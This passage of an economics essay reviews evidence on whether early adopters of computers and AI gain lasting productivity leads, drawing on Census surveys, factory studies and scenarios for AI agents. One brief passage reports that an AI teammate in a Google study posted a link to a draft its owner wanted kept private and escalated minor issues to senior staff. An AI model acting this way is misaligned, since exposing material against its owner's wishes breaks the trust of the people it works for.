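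Yearly turnover makes the top group of firms look less stable than it is. If 55 per cent of firms stayed each year and the others never returned, only 5 per cent of the original group would remain after five years. But in Amundsen and Poschke's Canadian data, 27 per cent of the firms in the top 1 per cent were there five years later. The two groups are not strictly comparable, but the difference suggests that many firms that leave the top soon return.

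It is less clear how many of the leaders were entrants. *Frontier firms, technology diffusion and public policy*, an earlier study of 23 countries, found that firms at the global frontier were typically younger, larger and more profitable than other firms. Within countries, however, Berlingieri and colleagues found that leading firms were slightly older. In the seven countries with good data on age, firms in the top tenth averaged 14 years old when ranked by labour productivity and 16 when ranked by TFP, compared with 13 or 14 for firms in the middle.

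On either measure, many of the leading firms must have been founded after large companies began using mainframes. A firm that was 15 years old in 2005 opened in 1990, so it could have been early to use the internet but not among the first to use computers. The averages cover a wide range of ages, though, and some of the leaders were surely much older companies that had computerised in the 1960s or 1970s.

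New firms continued to replace established ones, but more slowly than before. Fewer firms started, but those that did were more productive relative to established firms than earlier entrants had been. Andrews and colleagues interpret this as a sign that starting a firm had become harder, so only stronger firms tried or survived.

In early French cotton spinning, the productivity gap narrowed because nearly all the weak mills closed. In the 2000s, weak firms were becoming more likely to survive, and the gap grew. A widening gap may depend as much on how easily failing firms can stay open as on how far ahead the leaders are. But the cotton figures cover one industry over more than thirty years, while the modern ones cover whole economies for little more than a decade, so the modern gap could still narrow if many weak firms close later.

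None of these studies recorded when a frontier firm first used a computer or went online. There is only weak evidence that the most productive firms were also the first to adopt new technology. High productivity was a poor predictor of which American plants traded online in 1999 or which North Carolina mills would soon switch to electricity. Early adopters may have had a better chance than most of reaching the frontier, but an early start did not guarantee it, and many frontier firms probably got there for other reasons.

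## What do firms that adopted AI early show so far?

Researchers probably can no longer find out which of the leading firms of the 2000s were first to use a computer. They have a better chance of identifying early users of AI, because the US Census Bureau was already asking firms about it in 2023, when few used it. But the most detailed evidence on early users so far comes from factories that adopted AI before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022.

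### How many firms use AI

About 25 per cent of American businesses now use AI, according to Census Bureau figures that Lichtenberg reports in *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026). The rate in the same survey was 17.3 per cent in November 2025 (Kent Applied, *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*). The latest rate is 2.3 percentage points higher than firms had predicted six months earlier, whereas a Federal Reserve note (2026) found that their predictions for the first half of 2025 had been about right.

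The table shows AI use by firm size. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, calculated these rates by averaging the six surveys up to early October 2026.

| Number of employees | Firms using AI (%) |
|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | 23.3 |
| 5 to 9 | 21.1 |
| 10 to 19 | 22.1 |
| 20 to 49 | 23.8 |
| 50 to 99 | 27.9 |
| 100 to 249 | 33.5 |
| 250 or more | 40.7 |

Firm size makes little difference to AI use below 50 employees, and the very smallest firms use it slightly more than those with 5 to 19. Use varies more by industry. In May 2026, when the national rate was 19.8 per cent, Digital Watch's *US Census Bureau reports higher AI adoption among larger firms* put the rate at 39.7 per cent in the information industry, 33.9 per cent in finance and insurance, and about 14 per cent in retailing. According to Lichtenberg, more than 60 per cent of computing and publishing firms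 now use AI. A publisher that starts now is therefore late for its industry, though a retailer is probably still early.

A firm's apparent adoption date can depend on how the Bureau words its question. Until November 2025, the Bureau asked whether firms used AI in "producing goods or services", and about 12 per cent of the largest firms said yes. It then began asking about use in any business function, and by February 2026 the figure was about 30 per cent. Many of those firms had presumably been using AI for some time in areas such as marketing. In October 2026 the Bureau replaced "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in the question because of an executive order. That seems to have made little difference. The overall rate was 24.6 per cent just before the change.

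Other sources give much higher figures. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, conducted between November 2025 and January 2026. It found that 69 per cent of firms used AI. In the United States the share was 78 per cent, compared with the Census Bureau's figure of about 18 per cent at the time.

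The figures differ partly because some surveys count firms and others count workers. TechInformed describes the American 78 per cent as the share of the labour force whose employers had adopted AI. If nine firms have 10 employees each, one has 410, and only the largest uses AI, then 10 per cent of firms use it but 82 per cent of workers have an employer that does. Weighting by employment raises the Census Bureau's own figure from 18 to 32 per cent (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, 2026), so the difference in counting can explain only part of the gap. The questions also differed. The executives chose from a list that included robots and driverless vehicles, while the Bureau asked only about the previous two weeks.

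Ramp, a company that handles business spending, found that 55.9 per cent of firms in its data paid for an AI product in September 2026, according to *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026). The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) describes this as more than half of all businesses, but the figure covers only Ramp's customers, who may be unusually quick to buy new software. Paying for AI also doesn't show that a firm became more productive.

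### How many use it heavily

Most firms that use AI use it in only a few parts of the business. Bonney and colleagues analysed answers that about 117,000 American businesses gave between November 2025 and early 2026, roughly a tenth of those the Bureau had asked. Of the firms that used AI, 57 per cent used it in three or fewer of 15 business functions. About 8 per cent of all firms used it in four or more. The most common uses were in sales and marketing, strategy, and IT. Production, which electricity had transformed, was among the least common.

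Some firms also use AI without having formally adopted it. Employees used AI for work in 23 per cent of firms, but only 18 per cent of firms reported using it in a business function. A firm whose staff have used chatbots for two years might therefore appear in the data as a late adopter.

Even the executives who decide whether to adopt AI mostly use it lightly. In the four-country survey, they averaged 1.5 hours a week, and only 7 per cent used it for more than five hours. But this is changing quickly. In Britain, the share of executives who never used it fell from 45 to 25 per cent in less than a year.

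The surveys provide much less evidence about AI agents. For most of 2026 the Census Bureau listed "virtual agents" alongside voice recognition as examples of AI, so a firm could have answered yes because it used a simple customer-service chatbot. The executives' list had no entry for agents. The Technology Policy Institute's *AI Productivity and Uptake in Firms, the 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) summarises an index that documents the design and safety of 30 prominent agents, but not what firms gain from them. None of these sources shows which firms adopted agents early or how concentrated heavy use is.

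### American factories before ChatGPT

The most thorough study of early users is *The Rise of Industrial AI in America*, by McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2025). They worked with the Census Bureau to analyse a 2021 survey of about 28,500 manufacturing plants and separate Bureau records of AI use in 2017 at about 55,000 manufacturing firms. These firms used AI mainly to make predictions, for example to spot defects in photographs of finished goods or to forecast when a machine would break down. The data don't cover generative AI, which produces text or images, or modern AI agents.

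About 23 per cent of the plants used some AI in 2021, but on average it covered only 8 per cent of production. McElheran and colleagues scored each plant on how many tasks it used AI for and how many kinds of AI it had. They compared plants whose scores differed by one standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the scores are. The table shows how the difference in value added changed as they accounted for more of the other differences between plants.

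| What the comparison holds constant | Difference in value added (log difference × 100) |
|---|---|
| Other data-analysis tools only | +9.7 |
| Also computers and cloud services | +7.8 |
| Also industry, size, energy use and whether the firm has several plants | +0.6 |
| Also management, workers' education, unionisation and type of plant | −0.4 |
| Also the plant's age | −0.3 |
| Also buildings and machinery | −1.3 |

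The first row mostly reflects plant size, because large plants produce more and also use more AI. Controlling for size and industry removes nearly all of the apparent benefit. The last row compares plants with the same labour and capital, so it measures total factor productivity (TFP), which was 1.33 per cent lower at plants that used more AI. The estimate is imprecise, and the true shortfall could be anywhere from almost nothing to nearly 3 per cent.

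McElheran and colleagues argue that the true loss may be larger than estimated, because stronger firms are usually the ones that adopt a new technology, which makes its effects look better than they are. But their companion paper, as summarised by the Technology Policy Institute, reports that plants with higher labour productivity in 2019 were less likely to use AI by 2021. The relationship is statistically weak. If it is real, plants that used more AI may already have been slightly less productive before they adopted it, and the true loss may be smaller than estimated.

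### Why one estimate is 44 per cent

McElheran and colleagues also used an instrumental variable, which gave an estimated TFP loss of 44 per cent. The instrument came from a question about what had prevented or delayed the use of AI. About 12 per cent of plant managers mentioned a lack of AI expertise. They assumed that, after controlling for other differences such as management and education, a plant's answer affected its productivity only through its use of AI.

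The calculation is simplest for labour productivity. Plants that did not report a lack of expertise had AI scores 0.083 standard deviations higher than those that did. They also had labour productivity about 6.4 log points lower. If AI was the only reason for the lower productivity, then

effect of one standard deviation = −6.4 ÷ 0.083 = −77 log points

which is a fall of about 54 per cent. The same method gives −59 log points for TFP, or 44 per cent. The range of uncertainty runs from about 13 to 65 per cent.

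The method multiplies a small difference in productivity, and any error in it, by about twelve. For instance, ambitious managers may be more likely to notice that their plants lack AI expertise. If that accounted for 2 of the 6.4 points, the method would overstate the loss in labour productivity by 24 log points.

McElheran and colleagues checked for such problems in two groups where the answer about expertise did not predict the use of AI: workshops that make small batches to order, and plants belonging to single-plant firms. If expertise affected productivity only through AI, it should have made no difference to productivity in either group. They found no clear difference, which is somewhat reassuring, but the estimates are too imprecise to rule out one as large as the original 6.4 points.

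Even if the estimate is right, it applies only to plants that used more AI because they happened to have the expertise and would not have done so otherwise. These marginal adopters made up about 3 per cent of the sample. They were much less likely than other plants to keep their information in digital form, so their AI systems probably had poor data to learn from. McElheran and colleagues warn against applying the 44 per cent to businesses that were better prepared.

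### What went wrong in older plants

Using the same instrument, McElheran and colleagues estimated that a one-standard-deviation increase in AI use reduced TFP by 68 per cent in plants at least 25 years old. They found no clear loss in younger plants.

One reason seems to be that older plants stopped using management practices that had worked well. Ordinary workers became less likely to review performance figures or know production targets. To explain why this could matter, the researchers describe an earlier study of a car factory where workers wrote problems on whiteboards and managers used these notes to improve production across the factory. A plant that replaces such a system with software could lose what its workers know before the software works as well.

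McElheran and colleagues estimated that AI lowered older plants' management scores by 0.83 standard deviations. Earlier research implies that such a drop would reduce TFP by 29 to 32 per cent, so they attribute about half of the 68 per cent loss to abandoned practices. But the share is closer to a third when calculated in logarithms, which can be added together in a way that percentage losses cannot. The calculation also relies on the disputed instrument.

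Other changes suggest that using AI was disruptive. Plants that used more of it held more unfinished goods, perhaps because managers wanted a reserve in case the AI failed. They also acquired more robots and employed fewer workers. The estimated loss in profit was about $11 million, roughly the average plant's profit for the year.

A loss at one plant may not mean a loss for the whole firm. Plants that did not use AI had about 40 per cent higher labour productivity if other plants in the same firm used it. This could mean lessons or software spread quickly within a company. But the estimate uses a similar instrument, so it should be treated with the same caution as the 44 per cent estimate.

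### Did the early users recover?

McElheran and colleagues compared each manufacturing firm's performance in 2012, when they assumed none used AI, with its performance in 2017. For each additional standard deviation of AI use by 2017, a firm's value added fell by about 1.9 per cent relative to other firms with the same inputs.

Over the next four years, the early users that survived grew faster than other firms, though their gains in size were clearer than their gains in productivity. For each standard deviation of AI use in 2017, employment grew by an extra 0.8 per cent, sales by 0.5 per cent and sales per worker by 0.3 per cent. On average, early users therefore seem to have regained only about a sixth of the productivity they had lost, although the measures differ between the two periods.

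The results depended heavily on age. McElheran and colleagues' estimates can be written as two formulas, in log points:

change by 2017 = 7.9 − 3.07 × ln(age)

further change by 2021 = 1.97 − 0.51 × ln(age)

Here ln is the natural logarithm and age is the firm's age in years. The first formula gives value added for the same inputs, and the second gives sales per worker. The paper's summary mentions a labour productivity gain of about 2 per cent among younger plants, but that is the second formula's result for a one-year-old firm. The table gives the results for other ages.

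| Age of firm | Change by 2017 (log difference × 100) | Further change by 2021 (log difference × 100) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | +3.0 | +1.1 |
| 10 years | +0.8 | +0.8 |
| 25 years | −2.0 | +0.3 |
| 50 years | −4.1 | 0.0 |

By these estimates, firms aged between about 13 and 47 followed a J-curve, losing ground by 2017 and regaining at least part of it by 2021. Most of the manufacturers were probably in that range, since their average age was about 25. Younger firms were already ahead in 2017, while the oldest lost ground and had not begun to recover by 2021. However, the formulas used for these estimates only allow the effect to change smoothly with age. Some young firms may also have lost ground and recovered before 2017.

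The age pattern resembles the British results on cloud computing, where young firms grew after adopting it and older firms did not. Young firms may have had fewer established routines for AI to disrupt. Firms that aimed to enter new markets also had smaller early losses, perhaps because growth let them use their AI systems on more output.

The estimates of later gains cover only firms still operating in 2021, so they leave out any early adopter that closed because of its losses. McElheran and colleagues acknowledge that their growth estimates are probably too high and are less reliable than their estimates of the early losses.

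They also included any firm that first used AI after 2017 in the comparison group, rather than comparing early adopters with later adopters separately. Some of these later adopters may have been at the bottom of their own J-curves by 2021, which would exaggerate the early adopters' gains.

### Larger firms and market value

Studies of large companies have found better results. Yotzov and colleagues cite 2024 research by Babina and others that linked investment in AI to new products and higher company value. McElheran and colleagues suggest the results differ because large, publicly traded companies have advantages that most manufacturers lack.

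The results may also depend on how researchers measure AI use. McElheran and colleagues note that studies of listed companies often infer it from job advertisements. A company that advertises for AI specialists is probably building its own systems, and may be more committed to AI than a factory that bought a machine with AI built in.

A rise in company value is also weak evidence of higher productivity, because share prices reflect what investors expect. Yotzov and colleagues cite a study by Eisfeldt and others of the two weeks after ChatGPT's release. Companies whose employees did work that AI was likely to affect gained about 5 per cent in value relative to other companies, though hardly any of them could have become more productive so quickly.

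### A gain of 4 per cent in Europe

Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues (2026) provide the best evidence for a quick productivity gain. In *AI adoption, productivity and employment*, they use data on more than 12,000 firms in the European Union and the United States to estimate that AI raised labour productivity at European adopters by 4 per cent in the short run, without reducing employment.

To deal with selection, the researchers gave each European firm the AI adoption rate of similar American firms. They matched firms by industry, size, investment and other characteristics, according to Slashdot's *Study of 12,000 EU Firms Finds AI's Productivity Gains Are Real*. A German engineering company with 300 employees, for example, would get the rate for American engineering companies of about that size, whether or not it used AI itself. This prevents an unusually good manager at the German company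 from distorting the result. But if such companies were becoming more productive in both Europe and the United States for some other reason, the method could wrongly credit AI.

The researchers attribute the gain to more capital per worker, which does not necessarily raise TFP, so the result does not contradict the American finding that TFP fell. The firms may also have used different technology, because the American data end before generative AI became common.

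Medium-sized and large firms gained the most from AI and were also more likely to use it. According to the Slashdot summary, 45 per cent of large firms had adopted it, compared with 24 per cent of small ones. If small firms adopt later and gain less, the gap between large and small firms will grow. However, the 4 per cent figure is the average effect of adopting AI at all, so it does not show whether a firm that started three years earlier was still ahead of one that had just started.

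### Most executives see no effect

The executives that Yotzov and colleagues surveyed reported much smaller gains. 89 per cent said AI had made no difference to their firm's sales per employee over the previous three years. The researchers counted a small gain as 2.5 per cent and a large one as 7.5 per cent, and calculated an average gain of 0.29 per cent across all firms.

Since 69 per cent of firms used AI and only 11 per cent of executives reported any effect, at most about one user in six noticed a change. If the typical user had gained 4 per cent, many more should have reported a small gain. Executives may find such an effect hard to detect because sales rise and fall for many other reasons. The European estimate may also be too high, or reflect the extra equipment that firms bought along with AI. The surveys also cover different countries, and many of the executives' firms had probably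 started using AI only recently. In Britain, for example, the share of firms using AI rose from 61 to 71 per cent during 2025.

In the British data, AI use was higher at firms that were larger, paid more and had higher labour productivity. Older firms and those with older directors used it less, though the difference for older firms was less clear after allowing for other characteristics. Firms whose productivity had grown faster in 2025 were also more likely to use AI. Yotzov and colleagues did not record when each firm adopted, so they could not compare early with late adopters. But if the most productive firms are adopting first, some of their future lead will have existed before they used AI.

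The same problem affects Bonney and colleagues' finding that American firms using AI in more functions and tasks tended to report better commercial performance. Using AI widely may help a firm, but a successful firm also has more money and staff to try it in new places. Their survey covers only a few months, which is too short to show whether the wider AI use or the better performance came first.

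### When weaker workers gain most

Experiments with individual workers have found much larger gains than the surveys of firms have. Yotzov and colleagues cite, for example, an experiment by Noy and Zhang in which ChatGPT made people more productive at writing tasks. They also cite a 2025 study by Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, in which generative AI considerably raised the productivity of customer-support staff at a large software firm, with the largest gains among less skilled staff.

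In the customer-support study, the gap between workers narrowed, but they all worked for the same firm. The gap between firms can stay the same or grow while this happens, so the study doesn't show that AI will also help weak firms catch up with strong ones.

Suppose a skilled worker completes 120 tasks a week with or without AI, while a less skilled worker completes 80 without it and 100 with it. Without AI, a strong firm where half the workers are skilled averages 100 tasks per worker, and a weak firm averages 90. The table shows three possible outcomes.

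| Why the weak firm is behind, and who adopts AI | Strong firm's average with AI | Weak firm's average afterwards | Strong firm's lead, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only a quarter of its workers are skilled; both adopt | 110 | 105 | 11 per cent, then 5 per cent |
| Only a quarter of its workers are skilled; only the strong firm adopts | 110 | 90 | 11 per cent, then 22 per cent |
| Its workers are just as skilled, but poor scheduling wastes a tenth of their output; both adopt | 110 | 99 | 11 per cent both times |

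Less skilled workers gain equally in every case, but the weak firm catches up only in the first. The second case is closer to what the British survey suggests about who is adopting AI, at least for now. The third resembles what happened with computers in European workplaces, where much of the difference between firms came from how they managed people.

The gap between the two firms also depends on where the AI's knowledge comes from. If a supplier sells both firms a tool trained on the work of skilled people at many companies, the weak firm gets access to expertise it could not afford to hire. But if the strong firm trains the tool on records of its own best workers, it can help its newest employees without helping its rival.

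## What does the record predict for firms that adopt AI agents early or late?

How long earlier leads lasted depended on several conditions, including whether rivals could get the same knowledge. There is still very little evidence on firms that use agents heavily. Even at organisations that paid for ChatGPT Enterprise, OpenAI's workplace product, ordinary chatbots produced nearly all the output up to March 2026, according to *How Organizations Use AI* (Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues, 2026). Any prediction about agents therefore has to start from the conditions that mattered for earlier technologies and whether they still hold.

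### How far the comparison holds

Agrawal and colleagues point out that each technology brings its own benefit, which is a reason to be careful. In 2000, American businesses in large cities were more likely than others to have advanced internet software for running their own operations, which took expertise to install. Businesses in smaller places were somewhat more likely to use email and the web because communicating over distance was worth more to them, which the costs of adoption alone would not have predicted.

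Agrawal and colleagues argue that AI makes prediction cheaper, and that better predictions can set people in the same organisation against each other. Their example is a program that estimates the chance that a hospital patient is having a heart attack. Doctors can send the patient home, order a stress test for about $4,000, or go straight to catheterisation, an invasive procedure that costs about $28,000. Agrawal and colleagues used rough figures for the costs and benefits to doctors and administrators to work out what each group would prefer.

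| Predicted chance of a heart attack | Doctors prefer | Administrators prefer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 per cent | Sending the patient home | Sending the patient home |
| 15 per cent | A stress test first | A stress test first |
| 50 per cent | A stress test first | Catheterisation at once |
| 99 per cent | Catheterisation at once | Catheterisation at once |

Today's predictions are close to the 15 per cent row, where everyone agrees. A program that can identify patients with a 50 per cent chance would cause disagreement, and administrators may reject it for that reason even though it would help patients.

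Agents could cause more of these disputes, because they act as well as predict. *The Organizational AI Gap* (Mollick, 2026) describes a Google study that placed an AI teammate on more than 20 teams for five months. The AI did a lot of useful work, but it also took minor problems to senior people and posted a link to a draft that its owner wanted to keep private. Instead of removing shafts, as factories did when they electrified, a firm that adopts agents has to decide what an agent may do and whose instructions it follows.

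### Eight conditions

The table matches each condition to an earlier case and gives the outcome it points to.

| Condition for agents | Closest earlier case | Points to |
|---|---|---|
| Rented access, low fixed cost | Cloud computing at young British firms | Catch-up and replacement |
| Falling prices | Steam engines, which became cheaper each decade | Catch-up |
| Rapid replacement of models | Mobile networks, where the third generation ended the pioneers' lead | Catch-up |
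| Cheap open-weight substitutes | Personal computers, which let rivals match American Hospital Supply | Catch-up |
| Need to reorganise work | Electric motors in old factories | A lead of some years, and replacement of firms that cannot change |
| Private data and records of past work | No close case | Lasting lead |
| Customers won early | Cash machines | Lasting lead in profit or market share |
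| Scale | Data services, where a few large firms pulled far ahead | Lasting lead, unless a supplier bears the fixed cost |

The best evidence on rented access comes from a Chinese e-commerce platform. In *AI as Shared Business Infrastructure*, Barwick, Fang and colleagues (2026) studied an AI system that the platform built into its sellers' existing software. It wrote product listings, suggested suppliers and helped with customer service, and cost about $14 a month after a free trial. Among sellers with annual sales below about $700,000, adopting it raised monthly sales by 51.6 per cent, and the smallest sellers had the largest percentage gains. The platform had paid to develop the system, so small sellers avoided the kind of fixed cost that kept small American mills on water power.

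Sales by existing sellers, entry by new sellers and new products all grew more in categories where demand had been hard to predict and buyers had struggled to find what they wanted. Barwick and colleagues conclude that adopters did not grow only at other sellers' expense, which suggests that sellers who waited may have lost little. However, the 51.6 per cent gain in sales is an average, so it does not show whether the first adopters became more productive or stayed ahead of later ones.

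Apart from the cost of reorganising, a firm that rents an agent also has little reason to wait for a lower price, because it can start this year and still pay the lower price next year.

Lower prices may not reduce a firm's bills if its use grows. Among organisations that had adopted ChatGPT Enterprise by June 2025, output in tokens (the fragments of text in which suppliers measure use) rose nearly fourfold over the next nine months. If they had paid by the token, the price would have had to fall by about three-quarters to keep their bills level. A late firm can cheaply match what early firms did last year, but matching what they do now may cost more.

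Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, which makes it harder for a supplier to reserve good AI for favoured customers. Wingate, Burns and Barney noted in *Why AI Will Not Provide Sustainable Competitive Advantage* (MIT Sloan Management Review, 2025) that small models had come to perform as well as older ones ten times their size. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan expect highly capable models to remain widely available (*The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, 2026).

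When models change quickly, early adopters may learn methods that soon become useless. *Artificial Intelligence, Domain AI Readiness, and Firm Productivity* (2025) compares companies that recruited AI specialists in 2016 or 2017 with those that began later. For the later group, AI skills were worth more in fields where AI was readier for practical use. For the early group, the estimated benefit of readiness was about an eighth as large and could have been zero. The two groups may have differed in other ways, and these companies hired specialists rather than renting finished agents. Still, the result is consistent with the evidence from French spinning mills, where later owners built better mills.

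Reorganising is the condition most likely to slow late firms. Executives told Peck (2026), in *AI's anti-change agents*, that most companies have given workers AI tools but have not worked out what to do next. Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026), in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, found that in most occupations and tasks, fewer than half of American workers used generative AI, so people doing nearly the same job often differ in whether they use it. Mollick reports that in almost every company he hears about, a few teams of two or three people have become ten to a hundred times more productive, but the company as a whole has not. These figures are executives' impressions of their best teams, but the companies resemble the cotton mills that added motors to a building full of shafts.

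Kapoor and colleagues argue that how quickly AI affects society will depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on how fast AI's capabilities improve. If this holds for firms, an early adopter that needs years to reorganise will build its lead slowly, but a late adopter will then need years to catch up.

*AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (2026) found that companies in the early stages of integrating AI were 1 to 3 per cent less profitable than non-adopters, while those that had embedded it deeply were around 6 per cent more profitable. Deep adoption grew from 1 per cent in 2022 to 5.7 per cent in 2025. The profit figures look like a J-curve, in which profits fall while firms reorganise and then rise, though profitable companies may simply find it easier to afford deep adoption. The study found no significant link between AI and revenue per employee, so the extra profit is weak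 evidence of higher productivity.

Private data is the condition with the least precedent. Keeping records did not improve a mill's steam engine, but a firm can use records of its past work to instruct or train an agent. Agrawal and colleagues add that a hospital that rejects an early, imperfect program may never collect the data that would make it accurate enough for doctors and administrators to agree on using it. Records specific to one firm could support a lasting lead. But the Chinese platform combined information from all its sellers, so shops that joined late benefited from records earlier shops had helped create, and the data helped the platform more than it helped any early user.

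Winning customers early is likely to matter most where people seldom change supplier, as in banking. Agents may weaken this advantage by making it easier for customers to leave. Messer (2026), in *Collective[i] cofounder* reports that the company Curative cancelled a $600,000 contract with the software firm Salesforce and built a replacement in two months. Few customers had found business software so easy to replace.

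Early adopters benefit from scale mainly because they tend to be large. Chatterji and colleagues found that American listed companies that used ChatGPT Enterprise were bigger than those that did not, and spent more heavily on research and administration. McElheran and colleagues give the example of a system that inspects photographs of finished goods for defects. Training it has a large fixed cost, which a factory with more output can spread over more goods. The advantage shrinks if a supplier trains one system for many factories, as the Chinese platform did for its sellers.

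### The case for lasting divergence

Schubert (2026), in *Organizational Technology Ladders*, argues that adopting one technology makes the next easier to adopt. He used American job advertisements to test whether firms that took up remote work during the pandemic were quicker to take up generative AI. Firms that chose remote work may have differed from others in ways that also affected AI adoption, so he used differences in how strongly rival employers in the same labour markets pushed a firm to offer remote work. A rise of 10 percentage points in a firm's share of remote jobs in 2021 and 2022 increased the share of its advertisements mentioning generative AI by 0.4 percentage points in 2023 and 2024.

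Schubert argues that remote work made firms invest in data systems, security and technical staff, which they could then use for AI. He suggests that such effects may make productivity gaps between leading firms and laggards persist. This is a good answer to the point that new models make old skills obsolete, because a firm's lead can outlast any particular model if each technology leaves the firm better prepared for the next.

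However, the study measures what firms advertised for, not how productive they were. The effect was also considerably larger at firms that later ordered staff back to the office. Schubert interprets those orders as a sign that remote work had suited these firms badly, and suggests they turned to automation to escape the problem. Some firms may therefore have turned to the next technology because the last one had disappointed them, not because they were building on an earlier lead.

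A late firm can also hire people who have already learned elsewhere. *AI Spillover is Different* (2025) examines how AI knowledge passes between firms when staff change jobs, and treats firms with few layers of management as important sources of that knowledge. Lieberman doubted that early firms gain much by hiring scarce talent first because staff can take what they know to other firms.

Business writers make a bolder case. Messer, whose company sells AI, describes a "K-shaped" split between companies that rebuild their operations around AI and companies that only add AI features to old software. He points out that the number of customers paying Anthropic at least $100,000 a year rose from about 950 to over 11,900 in twelve months. In *From AI table stakes to AI advantage*, the consultancy McKinsey expects data pipelines, specially trained models and redesigned workflows to create lasting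 advantages, and the profits to pay for further improvements.

Both firms profit if executives fear being left behind. Messer's evidence also partly undermines his conclusion. More than nine in ten of those large customers were not paying that much a year earlier, so a firm can apparently become a heavy buyer quickly. And if Curative could replace a large software system in two months, a competitor that starts two years later probably could too. McKinsey's argument is stronger because redesigned workflows are harder to buy, but testing its claim that profits fund further improvement would require data on the same firms over several years.

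### The case for convergence

Wingate, Burns and Barney argue that an advantage lasts only if it is valuable, unique to one firm and hard to imitate. They accept that AI is valuable, but say it is neither unique to one firm nor hard to imitate. Computing hardware gets cheaper, researchers publish their methods, and more people train as AI specialists every year. They think private data may be a firm's best protection, but expect that protection to weaken as models need fewer examples to learn a new task.

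Barney argues in the University of Utah's *Don't look to AI for a competitive advantage* that if every toothbrush maker asks AI for seven new product ideas, they will all get much the same list. He and Martin Reeves also write that steam engines, electric motors and personal computers greatly raised productivity, but few of the firms that used them gained a lasting advantage, because almost every firm had to adopt them.

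The evidence on steam mills and cash machines mostly supports this, and the small Chinese sellers show how quickly AI can reach firms that could never have developed it. But equal access has not made firms converge. Almost any firm could buy computers by 2001, yet the productivity gap between frontier firms and the rest widened over the next twelve years. US-owned workplaces in Europe also got more from computers than other workplaces there. Barwick and colleagues cite an experiment by Otis and others in which an AI business assistant helped strong entrepreneurs and hurt weak ones, because the two groups acted on different parts of similar advice.

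Wingate and colleagues would probably accept much of this, since they say that firms can still differ in how creatively they use AI. They also expected people to stay better than AI at original thinking, which now looks doubtful. Mollick notes that in November 2026 a mathematician working with Anthropic's newest model proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics. This barely weakens Wingate and colleagues' main argument if every firm can rent the same ability.

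On balance, their argument is stronger for the agent itself, and Schubert's is stronger for the organisation around it. A firm that only rents an agent early has little that a rival cannot rent later. An early adopter has more of an advantage if it has used the time to clean up its records, retrain its staff and change who makes which decisions, though a rival may learn from its mistakes.

### The gap model with agents

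The model of the productivity gap can show how much depends on this difference. The following figures are a scenario, not a forecast. Suppose agents eventually raise a firm's productivity by 20 per cent (m = 20), a firm realises about half of the remaining gain each year (k = 0.7), and the late firm starts two years after the early one (D = 2). Then

gap in year 2 = 20 × (1 − e^(−1.4)) = 15.1 points

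gap in year 5 = 20 × e^(−3.5) × (e^(1.4) − 1) = 1.8 points

The early firm's lead in this scenario is large but brief. The assumed gain of 20 per cent is far more than executives expect. The executives Yotzov and colleagues surveyed predicted that AI would raise their firms' productivity by an average of 1.4 per cent over the next three years, while the early firm here gains 17.5 per cent in its first three. If 1.4 per cent were the entire benefit, the early firm's lead would never be much more than 1 percentage point.

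Now suppose AI keeps improving, and each year of use adds another 5 points to a firm's productivity on top of the original gain. The late firm then starts 10 points further behind. As before, it closes this extra gap if it can start with the current version, but not if it has to repeat every stage of the early firm's reorganisation.

| Assumption | Gap in year 2 | Year 5 | Year 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
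| One gain of 20 per cent | 15.1 | 1.8 | 0.1 |
| One gain of 20 per cent, slower reorganisation (k = 0.3) | 9.0 | 3.7 | 0.8 |
| 5 more points every year, late firm starts with current version | 25.1 | 3.1 | 0.1 |
| 5 more points every year, late firm can skip half of each stage | 25.1 | 7.5 | 5.1 |
| 5 more points every year, late firm repeats every stage | 25.1 | 11.8 | 10.1 |

The second row is closer to what Kapoor and colleagues' argument implies, and its gap is twice as large by year 5.

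The technology improves equally fast in the last three rows, but the gap by year 10 ranges from almost nothing to 10 points. A late firm can use a supplier's new model as soon as anyone else, but staff who know when to distrust an agent's work are harder to get.

Speed also matters. A late firm that went through every stage twice as fast as the early firm would have made up the extra 10 points by year 4.

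### Where the analogy may break

Agents can do some of the work of installing other agents, such as writing the software that connects two systems or sorting through years of badly kept records. Electric motors could not help rearrange factories in this way. If this work is the main obstacle, late firms could catch up much faster than they did with computers. Curative's two-month project is an encouraging example, though it comes from only one company. Agents seem less able to settle disputes about people's jobs. In the companies Mollick describes, highly productive small teams caused political infighting and intruded on the work of legal, marketing and sales departments.

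Agents might instead help early firms widen their lead, if they can improve the methods of the firm that uses them. Suppose a firm's output starts at 100 and rises by 5 in its first year with agents, and each year's rise is 50 per cent larger than the last because the agents keep finding better ways to find improvements. After two years the early firm produces 112.5, while a rival that is just adopting agents produces 100. Three years later they produce about 166 and 124. The early firm's lead has grown from 12.5 to 34 per cent, even though the rival gained as much in its first three years with agents as the early firm did.

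None of the earlier technologies clearly worked like this for its users. Kapoor and colleagues take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, but they see a "growing chasm" between its performance on tasks with easily checked answers and on open-ended ones. When they had agents attempt open-ended research, expert reviewers rejected the resulting papers. A widening lead is therefore most plausible where a firm can quickly measure the effect of each change, as with delivery routes or online advertisements. It is less plausible for changes like reorganising a department, where results take months to appear and have many causes.

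The argument for convergence also assumes that suppliers will sell their best models. Makers of electric motors had an incentive to sell to as many factories as possible, and one power company invested in cotton mills to create customers. An AI laboratory might earn more by keeping its strongest model and using it to compete with its customers, or by selling it to only a few of them. Firms without that model would then be behind whether they adopted early or late, and access would matter more than experience. Kapoor and colleagues expect capable models to remain widely available, which makes this less likely, but those models could still be a generation behind the best.

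New firms built around agents fit the historical pattern better. *Small businesses that use AI regularly made about $47,000 more* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports a JPMorganChase Institute study of bank records from about 124,000 small American businesses. The study compares businesses that began paying for AI every month with those that only tried it.

| Age of business | Revenue compared with businesses that only tried AI, months 13 to 18 |
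|---|---|
| 3 years or less | 6.1 per cent higher |
| 4 to 7 years | 7.3 per cent higher |
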